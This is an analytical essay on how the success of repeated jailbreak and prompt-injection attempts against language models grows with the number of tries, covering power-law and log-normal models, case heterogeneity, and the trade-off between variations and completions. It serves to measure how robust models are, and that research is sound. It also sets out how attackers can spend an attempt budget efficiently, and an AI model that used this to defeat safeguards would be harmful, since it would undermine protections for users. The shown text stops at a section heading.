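# Correlated Attempts and the Effective Number of Independent Tries Against an AI System

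## The formula for repeated attempts and its three assumptions

Developers test an AI system's safeguards by trying to defeat them. A tester asks a chatbot for something it should refuse, or plants an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will read, and records whether the system complies. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of tries or targets on which the attack succeeded. But attackers can try more than once, and a system that resists 999 of every 1,000 tries may still fail against someone with the patience or software to try several thousand times.

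If each try against an AI system succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This probability approaches 1 as N grows, for any p above zero, so people use the formula to argue that every AI system will eventually fail. The strength of this argument depends on how closely real tries resemble the independent tries the formula assumes.

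### What happens in one attempt

An attempt is one try at making the system fail. An attacker writes an input, the model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another AI model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a series of random draws, and chance can affect each one.

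The attacker may be a person, or a program that picks at random among many wordings of one request. The attack distribution is the set of inputs that a given attacker can produce, with their probabilities, and each attempt draws one input from it.

The model's answer also depends on chance. A language model writes one word at a time, picking each at random from candidates weighted by likelihood. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word, so the same input should always produce the same answer, but *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that the output of some models varied even then.

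A judge that is itself a language model can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten answers, seven of them plainly harmful and three borderline ones that the judge flags half the time. The measured success rate can then be anywhere from 70% to 100%. In their experiments, they counted an attack prompt as successful only if the judge flagged it ten times in a row. Under that rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%.

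A case is one thing that the attacker wants to achieve, such as one harmful request or one scenario with a planted instruction. For a given case, p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all the sources of chance in the attempt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) separates variations, which are different wordings or forms of one request, from completions, which are the answers that the model samples for one wording. Each variation has its own probability of drawing an unsafe completion, and p is the average of these probabilities over the variations. An attacker who chooses evenly between two wordings, one that never works and one that works 2% of the time, has a p of 1%. An attacker who sends only the wording that works has a p of 2% on the same case against the same model, so p depends on how the attacker chooses wordings as well as on the model.

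The budget, N, is the number of attempts on each case. P_N is the share of cases on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Researchers usually write it as ASR@N, for attack success rate at N attempts. P_1 is the average of p over the cases, or p̄.

### From one attempt to many

The chance of at least one success is awkward to calculate directly, because successes can come on any attempt and in any number. The chance of no success at all is easy. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If its outcome has no bearing on the next attempt, both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further attempt multiplies the result by another 1 − p. All N attempts therefore fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Either they all fail or at least one succeeds, so

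P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the system withstands all of 1,000 attempts with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 63%. Over 5,000 attempts, the probability that the system withstands them all falls to 0.0067, and the attacker's chance rises to 99.3%. Although 1,000 attempts yield one success on average, 37% of such runs contain none, because some of the others contain two or three. The attacker's chance of at least one success reaches 50% at 693 attempts and 99% at about 4,600.

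Nothing about the individual attempt improves along the way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, make this point with p = 1%, where the chance of success goes from 1% to about 60% over 90 attempts that are each as weak as the first. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse.)

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation relies on equal rates, on independence and on a p above zero.

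Equal rates means that every attempt has the same p in every case the formula is applied to. An AI system breaks this assumption if it refuses some requests far more firmly than others. Independence means that the outcome of one attempt does not change the next one's chance of success. A system breaks this assumption if it treats a reworded request exactly as it treated the original, or if it always gives the same answer to the same input. The third assumption, that p is above zero, fails when the system has no flaw for the attacker to find. For example, an email assistant that has no ability to move money will not do so, whatever instruction it reads.

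Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt as they go, or requests that differ in difficulty. They also note that their data do not establish that p is above zero for every possible request. Feng and colleagues give each request its own p but still explicitly assume that attempts are independent.

If p varies from case to case but is always above zero, and the attempts are independent, the formula with p̄ overestimates P_N, which still approaches 100% but more slowly. If p is exactly zero in a fifth of the cases, P_N can never exceed 80% at any budget. An argument that failure is nearly certain at a stated budget therefore needs all of the assumptions, or something close to them. The weaker argument that failure must happen eventually doesn't require equal rates, but it still requires p to be above zero.

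### A measured curve: Claude Opus 4.5

Real tests show how inaccurate the formula can be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it included results from a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The test came from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

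Gray Swan built its benchmark from a public contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running 22 models. The contest had 44 scenarios, each with a simulated agent, simulated tools and a goal for the attacker. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and human experts decided appeals. The organisers then filtered the entries with a stricter judge and kept 4,700 attacks.

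According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with a subset of attacks that had worked on several models, not only on their original target. A single attempt in this test is therefore much stronger than one a casual attacker would come up with. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the success rates from the chart in Anthropic's announcement: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. The table compares them with the rates the formula gives for p = 4.7%.

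| Budget (N) | Measured success (P_N) | 1 − (1 − 0.047)^N | Effective number of attempts (N_eff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 20.7 |

The formula is off by less than five percentage points at ten attempts, so a test that stopped there might make it seem accurate enough. At a hundred attempts, it predicts that 0.8% of cases will survive, but 37% did in the test. Almost all of this error comes from the later attempts. Of the cases that survived the first ten, 44% were broken in the next ninety, compared with the nearly 99% that the formula predicts.

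The measured 63% is still worrying. Willison saw the chart as bad news because one attack in twenty got through and ten attempts succeeded a third of the time, and he concluded that builders should design their applications assuming that a motivated attacker will succeed. Models have since improved. On a newer benchmark, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. A rate of 99.2% would mean that a hundred strong attempts succeed in nearly every case, but at the measured 63% they fail in more than a third of cases. We cannot determine from the formula whether a thousand attempts would succeed in the remaining cases.

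### The effective number of attempts

The last column of the table expresses the shortfall as a number of tries. The effective number of attempts, N_eff, is the number of independent attempts, each succeeding at the measured single-attempt rate, that would produce the observed P_N. To find it, put P_1 in the place of p and N_eff in the place of N:

P_N = 1 − (1 − P_1)^N_eff.

Moving the 1 across and taking logarithms of both sides gives

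N_eff = ln(1 − P_N) / ln(1 − P_1).

For Opus 4.5, the effective number of independent attempts at ten attempts is ln(0.664) / ln(0.953) = −0.409 / −0.0481, or about 8.5. At a hundred attempts it is ln(0.370) / ln(0.953) = −0.994 / −0.0481, or about 20.7. Gray Swan's hundred attempts per case therefore succeeded in as many cases as about 21 independent attempts would have. The first ten were equivalent to 8.5 independent attempts, and the next ninety added only about 12.

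When the formula holds, N_eff equals N at every budget. Here the ratio of N_eff to N drops from 85% at ten attempts to 21% at a hundred, so it would be a mistake to apply the 21% to a budget of 1,000 and report 210 effective attempts. N_eff can also be larger than N, for instance when an attacker learns from each refusal and makes better attempts later. Calculating N_eff requires a P_1 above zero, because it involves dividing by ln(1 − P_1), which is zero when P_1 is zero. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. With one answer to each request, none of their judges counted a success. With 100 answers to each, their strictest judge counted success on half of the requests. A test like this one has no N_eff until somebody measures the single-attempt rate on a sample large enough to include a success.

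N_eff measures the size of the shortfall but not its cause, as two invented systems show. In the first, 37% of cases have no flaw, and each attempt on any other case succeeds independently with probability 7.5%. Its success rate is 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred, almost exactly the Opus 4.5 curve. In the second, each distinct attempt has a 4.7% chance of success on every case, but only 21 of the attacker's hundred attempts are distinct, and the copies succeed or fail with their originals. Its success rate at a hundred attempts is 64%. N_eff at a hundred attempts is about 21 for both systems. A second hundred attempts, all distinct and new, would leave the first system at 63% and raise the second above 99%, so predicting the effect of more attempts requires knowing the cause of the shortfall.

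### Why a rate needs its budget, its cases and its judge

P_N moves from 4.7% to 63.0% for one model on one benchmark, so the phrase "attack success rate" conveys little on its own. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is also misleading because most published rates measure the fraction of goals that attackers reached, not the fraction of attacks that worked. They examine a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The paper's method had 392 answers per request in which to succeed, while the rival had one. If the answers are independent, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

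Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that had a 31% success rate in an earlier study, which used one answer per request. They sent each request 50 times to the same model at a high temperature, with no attack applied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Their judge differed from the earlier one, though they expected the two to mostly agree. Comparing two attacks at different numbers of attempts can even change which one looks stronger. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on one model and found that the one with the lower success rate at a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

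The choice of cases matters as much. Ten of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against the policy of OpenAI, one of the providers whose rules the list drew on, and found one clear violation, seven borderline requests and two that broke no rule. Answering the last two is not a failure, but it counts as one in the rate. Averaging over cases also hides differences between them. The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 describes a collection of scenarios, and an attacker who cares about only one of them may face much better or much worse odds.

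The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers per request from Llama 2. The success rate was 100% under a rule that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model that graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the answers by hand, they got roughly 42%, a figure they call informal. Some of the answers that passed the refusal-phrase rule were incoherent text. The gap was wider for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, with a success rate of 96.0% under the refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% under the grading model.

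Two equally accurate judges can report different failure rates for the same system if they err in different directions. For the same reason, one judge can report different rates for two systems that fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge reports a 60% failure rate for the first system, where it raises more false alarms, and 46% for the second, where it misses more failures.

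Making more attempts per case makes false alarms worse, because a single one is enough to mark a case as broken. Suppose a system never fails, but its judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100. If those errors are independent, the formula applies to them as it does to real failures, with the false-alarm rate in place of p. After 100 attempts per case, the test will mark about 63% of the cases as broken.

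## Cases that differ in how easily they fail

The formula predicted that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 in 99.2% of cases, but the measured figure was 63.0%. A gap like this appears whenever some cases are much easier to break than others. The error comes from setting p to the average success rate over all cases. The formula is correct for a single case when p is the success rate for that case.

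### Many attempts on one case

Suppose a tester sends one harmful request to a chatbot 100 times, each time in a new conversation. If the chatbot's answer depends only on the current conversation, earlier attempts can't affect later ones. If the tester also picks the wording at random in the same way each time, the attempts are independent and all have the same p, so the formula holds exactly. It would stop holding if the tester rewrote the request after reading the refusals, or if the provider blocked the account after the tenth try.

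Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* against records of repeated attacks on several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The records covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. When pooled across all the requests, that chance fell far more slowly on most of the models.

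### Why the average overstates success

Suppose that a test contains two kinds of case. One case in ten is easy, and a single attempt on it succeeds 40% of the time. The other nine are hard, and a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. The average success rate is

p̄ = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 4.09%.

With p = 4.09%, the formula predicts success in 98.5% of cases after 100 attempts. But 100 attempts actually break practically all of the easy cases, which are 10% of the total, and 9.5% of the hard ones, which adds another 8.6 percentage points. The true P_100 is therefore 18.6%, so the 100 attempts are equivalent to only about five independent ones.

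| Budget (N) | True success (P_N) | Formula with p̄ = 4.09% | Effective number of attempts (N_eff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10.8% | 34.1% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 18.6% | 98.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 66.9% | over 99.9% | 26 |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 122 |

The average misleads because it describes none of the cases. It also stops applying to the remaining cases once attempts begin, since the easy ones break first and leave the hard ones behind. A randomly chosen case has a 4.1% chance of breaking on the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, and the chance on the next attempt drops to 2.6%. After ten failures it is 0.13%. The Opus 4.5 curve slows down in a similar way, though perhaps not for this reason alone.

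The formula with the average can never underestimate success when attempts on each case are independent. The proof uses the curve (1 − p)^N, which gives the chance that a case survives N attempts. For two or more attempts, this curve bends upwards everywhere between p = 0 and p = 1 (its second derivative, N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2), is never negative). A curve that bends upwards lies on or above any of its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at p̄ gives, for every case,

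(1 − p)^N ≥ (1 − p̄)^N − N(1 − p̄)^(N−1) × (p − p̄).

Now average both sides over all the cases. The last term disappears, because the differences p − p̄ average to zero. This leaves

average of (1 − p)^N ≥ (1 − p̄)^N.

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

average of 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N.

The left side is the true P_N and the right side is the formula's prediction. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The two sides are equal at N = 1, and for larger N only if every case has the same p.

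N_eff therefore can't exceed N if differences between cases are the only departure from the formula. By a related inequality, the ratio of N_eff to N can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. In the example, it falls from 27% at ten attempts to 4.9% at a hundred and 2.4% at five thousand, where it levels off. By then only hard cases are left, and each further attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%.

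An attacker who wants only one of the easy cases has a 92% chance of success within five attempts, however low P_N is for the test as a whole.

### Independent for each case, dependent overall

Attempts can be independent within each case but dependent for an observer who doesn't know which kind of case is under attack. A failure gives this observer evidence about the case, and therefore about the next attempt. Such a sequence of outcomes is exchangeable, which means that reordering it does not change its probability. For example, "success, failure, failure" is as likely as "failure, failure, success".

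Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if a value of p were drawn at random and independent attempts were then made with that p. For repeated attempts on a randomly chosen case, choosing the case is the draw of p. The share of cases still unbroken after N attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^N, whatever the distribution of p. The theorem does not cover an attacker who learns, because the attempts get better over time and their order therefore matters.

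### The same mistake in software reliability

Engineers made a similar assumption about computer programs decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few of them would make a very reliable system.

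Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by independent teams may not fail independently. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². If failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ, which is smaller by the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if θ is the same for practically every input.

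Their example uses two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, because the shared condition correlates the results even though neither coin affects the other.

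An input in this argument corresponds to a case, and a program corresponds to an attempt. An attacker's N attempts are a form of redundancy, since a case survives only if all of them fail. The pairwise correlation between two attempts on a randomly chosen case follows directly from the variance:

ρ = variance of p / (p̄ × (1 − p̄)).

For the coins, ρ is 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04. For the test with easy and hard cases, it is about 0.37, even though no attempt copies or influences another. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variance matters here, not how high the failure rate is. If a system fails rarely but its failures concentrate on a few cases, its attempts can still be far from independent.

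Small departures from independence can have large effects. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and all the programs are correct on about 99% of inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but under their distribution it takes seventeen. They had no measurements of θ at the time and chose the distribution because it seemed plausible.

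Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from one specification and without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

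Some of the coincidences came from different programmers making the same mistake. For example, more than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as zero. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of any problem are more difficult, so different people fail in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more often than common ones.

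The experiment used students and a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson said in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. But Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics doesn't depend on the experiment's result. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of input and the choice of program play interchangeable roles in their model, and that programs are less likely to fail together if their developers use deliberately different methods. By analogy, an attacker may gain more from mixing unrelated methods than from repeating one, because a case that is hard for one method may be easier for another.

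### How a power law arises

Real tests contain many levels of difficulty, not just two. To predict P_N, we need the whole distribution of p across cases, especially near zero, because cases with very small p take the most attempts to fail.

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. It is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) and its average is α / (α + β). α controls how many cases lie near zero. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so a large group of cases is very hard to break.

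Feng and colleagues derive the share of unbroken cases under this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another curve of the Beta type and its area has a known form. The average of (1 − p)^N is exactly

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket is very close to N^−α, so

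share of unbroken cases ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^−α.

This is a power law, so multiplying the budget by ten always divides the unbroken share by 10^α. The simplest example is α = β = 1, where every value of p is equally likely. The unbroken share is then exactly 1 / (N + 1). The average p is 50%, so the formula predicts that about one case in a thousand will survive ten attempts, but one in eleven does.

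The exponent can also be found without the gamma function. After N attempts, most cases with p well above 1/N have broken and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of cases with p below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of cases with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the unbroken share scales as N^−α.

In a simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average p of 9.1%. The exact expression leaves 26% of cases unbroken after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000, so N_eff is about 14, 24 and 33. The formula that uses only the average p predicts fewer than one unbroken case in 10,000 after 100 attempts. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds the same amount to N_eff, here a little under ten. Cutting the unbroken share to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.4), or about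 316, times as many attempts.

The exponent also affects comparisons between attacks. An attack that always works on 20% of cases and never on the others looks four times as strong at one attempt as an attack that works 5% of the time on every case. But the first attack's success rate never rises above 20%, and the second passes it at the fifth attempt. A less extreme version of this effect is how one attack could overtake another by the fifteenth attempt in Feng and colleagues' comparison. They use fitted values of α and β to forecast success at budgets too expensive to test.

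### Where the power law came from

Researchers saw the power law in attack records before they could explain it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made thousands of randomly varied attempts at each harmful request, using text, images and audio. They found that −log(P_N) was close to a × N^−b, where a and b depended on the model and the type of input. When P_N is close to 1, −log(P_N) nearly equals 1 − P_N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, so b plays the same role as α.

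They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast success at larger budgets. At 7,200 attempts the error was 6.3% for images and 2.5% for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack succeeded most often. If a fixed power law held, the errors would not all be in the same direction, so on those models the unbroken share was probably falling faster than the curve predicted.

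Schaeffer and colleagues, who included several members of that team, pointed out that the finding was odd. Under the formula, each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with N, so it is not obvious why the average over requests should fall more slowly. They proved that the distribution of p near zero determines how the average falls. If the density there is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share falls as N^−b. Under mild conditions the reverse is also true, and a power law with exponent b implies a density of that form. The Beta distribution is one of several that qualify. A distribution in which p has a minimum above zero does not, because the unbroken share then falls at least exponentially.

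Their theorem explains an exception in the original records. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, the unbroken share fell faster than any power law. The attacks broke all 159 requests within the budget, so the model had no group of very hard cases to slow the average down. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same two patterns outside security, in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the exponential formula, and the average over problems followed a power law.

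The proof covers budgets that grow without limit and densities arbitrarily close to zero, but experiments cover neither. With 1,000 attempts per case, a case with p = 0.01% and a case with p = 0.0001% will usually both show no successes. A curve that fits well over the tested range therefore gives little information about the difference between them, although that difference determines what happens at a million attempts.

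### Does the curve turn exponential?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens after many attempts. Both calculate the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts as the average of (1 − p)^N, where p is a case's chance of being broken on each attempt, but they differ on how p is distributed among the hardest cases.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that attack success can shift from power-law to exponential growth. On open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, they compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus text that an automated method had computed to weaken the model's refusals. A small open model judged the answers. Without the added text, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell as a power law in the number of sampled answers. With it, the share fell much faster on the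 weaker models.

Their minimal explanation is a floor on p. Suppose that even the hardest case has some success rate p_min above zero. Every (1 − p)^N is then at most (1 − p_min)^N, and the unbroken share behaves like

C × e^(−μN) × N^−ν, with μ = −ln(1 − p_min),

where C and ν depend on how many cases lie close to the floor. If p_min is zero, μ is zero as well and only the power law remains. If p_min is positive, the exponential factor takes over once N is well above 1/p_min. A floor of 0.1% would be almost invisible in a test of 100 attempts per case but would dominate one of 10,000.

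The data from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, fit this description. On plain requests, the measured probability of a safe answer reached 100% for the safest requests. With the added text, it reached only about 90%, so the model failed about one time in ten even on the most resistant request. At that rate, fewer than 1% of cases could produce 44 safe answers in a row. A stronger OpenAI model followed a power law even under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that the strength of the attack relative to the model's safeguards determines which law applies. They also derive both laws from a physics model of a disordered magnet, in which the attack acts as an external magnetic field. A weak field produces a power law and a strong one produces exponential growth.

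In some of their measurements, the curve flattens when the unbroken share falls to about one in a thousand. They attribute this flattening to numerical limits in their code. They did not test systems with additional defences.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago disputes both the power law and the explanation of the crossover. In his model, each case has a barrier equal to minus the logarithm of its p. The barriers approximately follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so p approximately follows a log-normal distribution. Very small values of p are rarer under a log-normal distribution than under any Beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, instead of staying fixed.

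Biroli's fit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, shows the effect. The fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so the log-normal law leaves about 37% of cases unbroken after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by about five, and the second divides it by about seventeen. Assuming a constant exponent based on the first two figures would give 1.3% at 10,000 attempts, about three times the log-normal figure.

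Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and never levelled off. A Beta distribution also has a lower apparent exponent at small budgets, but its exponent must eventually settle at α. For the two Qwen models with long runs, Biroli fitted both laws to budgets of up to 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with results at larger budgets. The log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

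On one of the models, the data eventually turned exponential, at around 1,000 attempts. Biroli attributes this to the finite size of the data set, because once the attacks have broken nearly all the other requests, only the hardest one remains. With 400 requests, each is 0.25% of the total, so an unbroken share below that level measures the chance that the last request is still unbroken. That chance shrinks exponentially because the formula applies to a single case. At that point the measured exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100.

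The best evidence for this explanation comes from repeating the analysis on random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the log-normal law until its hardest request dominated, and larger subsets followed it up to larger budgets. If the model had a real floor on p, adding requests would not keep delaying the crossover. With a stricter judge, the crossover also moved beyond the experiment's 10,000 attempts.

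But the experiment does not settle what Halder and colleagues saw. Most of Biroli's attempts added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which an outside attacker cannot do. He checked that the structure of his framework also holds for random changes to the characters of the request. He states that it does not describe attacks that improve their text step by step, which is how Halder and colleagues' added text was produced. A strong attack of this kind could plausibly raise p to 10% on every request in a list. Biroli's models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When people read a sample of one model's answers that his main judge had marked as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of the verdicts. Repeating the analysis with the stricter judge changed the fitted barriers but not the quality of the forecasts.

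The two explanations can both be right, for different attacks. Under the floor explanation, the safest request in a list is typical of the safest requests anywhere, whereas under the finite-data explanation, a longer list would contain safer ones. Testing a few hundred requests can show that all of them break quickly, but it gives much weaker evidence about a rare request with a p of one in a million. Rerunning the stronger attacks on random subsets of a much longer list would help separate the explanations. If there is a real floor, the crossover would stay at about the same budget as the subsets grew, but a finite-data effect would push it to larger budgets.

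The dispute matters most for claims about a specific number of attempts. Under a fixed power law with α = 0.4, 40% of the cases that survive 1,000 attempts also survive 10,000. Under the log-normal law for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 6% do, and if p has a floor of 0.1%, at most about one in 8,000 do. Under all three laws, the unbroken share eventually approaches zero, because p is above zero for practically every case. None of them can be used to tell whether a case that has survived every attempt so far has a small p or no flaw at all.

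## Attempts that are near-copies of one another

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on one case by sending 10 inputs 100 times each. Each input either always works or never works, and one possible input in a hundred always works, so a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%. Repeating an input always gives the same result, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to exactly 10 independent ones. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The formula, which treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, gives 1 − 0.99^1000, or over 99.9%.

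This shortfall comes from repetition, not from differences between cases, since there is only one case. Real attempts are rarely such exact copies, because a model may refuse an input once and comply the next time. Many attempts fall somewhere between an exact copy and an independent try.

### Variations and completions

Partial copying can be measured by counting request variations and their completions separately. An attacker sends N variations of a request and samples M completions of each, for a budget of N × M attempts. N now counts variations, and p_a is the probability that one completion of variation a succeeds.

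The model samples the completions independently, so all M completions of variation a fail with probability (1 − p_a)^M. The attacker picks variations at random, so a single variation yields nothing with a probability equal to the average of (1 − p_a)^M over all variations. If the attacker picks the N variations independently, they all yield nothing with that average raised to the power N. For one case, therefore,

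P(at least one success) = 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p_a)^M]^N.

The success rate for a whole test is the average of this expression over the cases. *Escaping Alignment* uses this two-level formula to describe every combination of N and M with one set of fitted numbers.

With one completion per variation, the bracket equals 1 − p and the formula reduces to the original. It then makes no difference whether a p of 1% comes from every variation working occasionally or from a few working always. With several completions per variation, it can make a very large difference. The table shows the chance of at least one success for three hypothetical systems, each with p = 1% and facing 1,000 attempts.

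| Variations × completions | Every variation works 1% of the time | One variation in ten works 10% of the time | One variation in a hundred always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 × 10 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 63.4% |
| 10 × 100 | over 99.9% | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 1 × 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

No entry increases when the attacker switches from new variations to repeated completions. The proof that an average over cases overstates success also holds when variations replace cases, so M completions of one variation are never more likely to succeed than M new variations.

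Repeated completions can still be the more compute-efficient way to run a test, because the model has to process an input only once, however many answers it writes. If processing an input takes as much compute as writing one answer, about four completions per variation is most efficient, according to Biroli's fit for a small Qwen model.

### When an extra completion counts in full

If M × p_a is far below 1 for every variation, then (1 − p_a)^M is close to 1 − M × p_a, and its average is close to 1 − Mp. The chance that every attempt fails is then about e^(−NMp). Only the product of N and M matters, so another completion of an existing variation helps as much as one completion of a new variation. This stops being true when M approaches 1/p_a for the best variations. Those variations have probably succeeded by then, and most further completions go to variations that rarely or never work.

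Biroli's model writes the success probability of a variation as

p_a = e^(−α) × e^(−η/T),

where T is the temperature. The first factor is the same for all variations of a case, and the second, which is at most 1, differs from one variation to the next. No variation can succeed more often than e^(−α), so completions count in full as long as M is far below e^α. For a typical case, the fitted values put e^α at about 15 for Gemma-2-9B-it, 9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Against the Llama model, even a second completion is worth less than a new variation.

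The value of further completions falls gradually. In the typical case Biroli gives for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single attempt succeeds 4.9% of the time. By the two-level formula, 10 completions of one variation are equivalent to 6.8 new variations, 100 to about 22, and 1,000 to about 40. After that, every tenfold increase adds roughly 19. Further completions add nothing only when every variation that can work has already succeeded, as in the opening example.

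Biroli tested the model on grids of up to 100 variations and 300 completions per request. With five fitted numbers per language model, it reproduced the success rates on the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct grid (up to 100 variations and 100 completions) with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every request separately took 800 numbers and gave an error of 3.4 points.

The exchange rate between completions and variations can change with the attack, even for the same language model. When Biroli changed the strength of the random noise he used to create variations of each request, one model's typical e^α fell from about 150 at the weakest setting to about 4 at the strongest. A figure measured with one attack therefore can't be applied to another.

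### New wording against two kinds of defence

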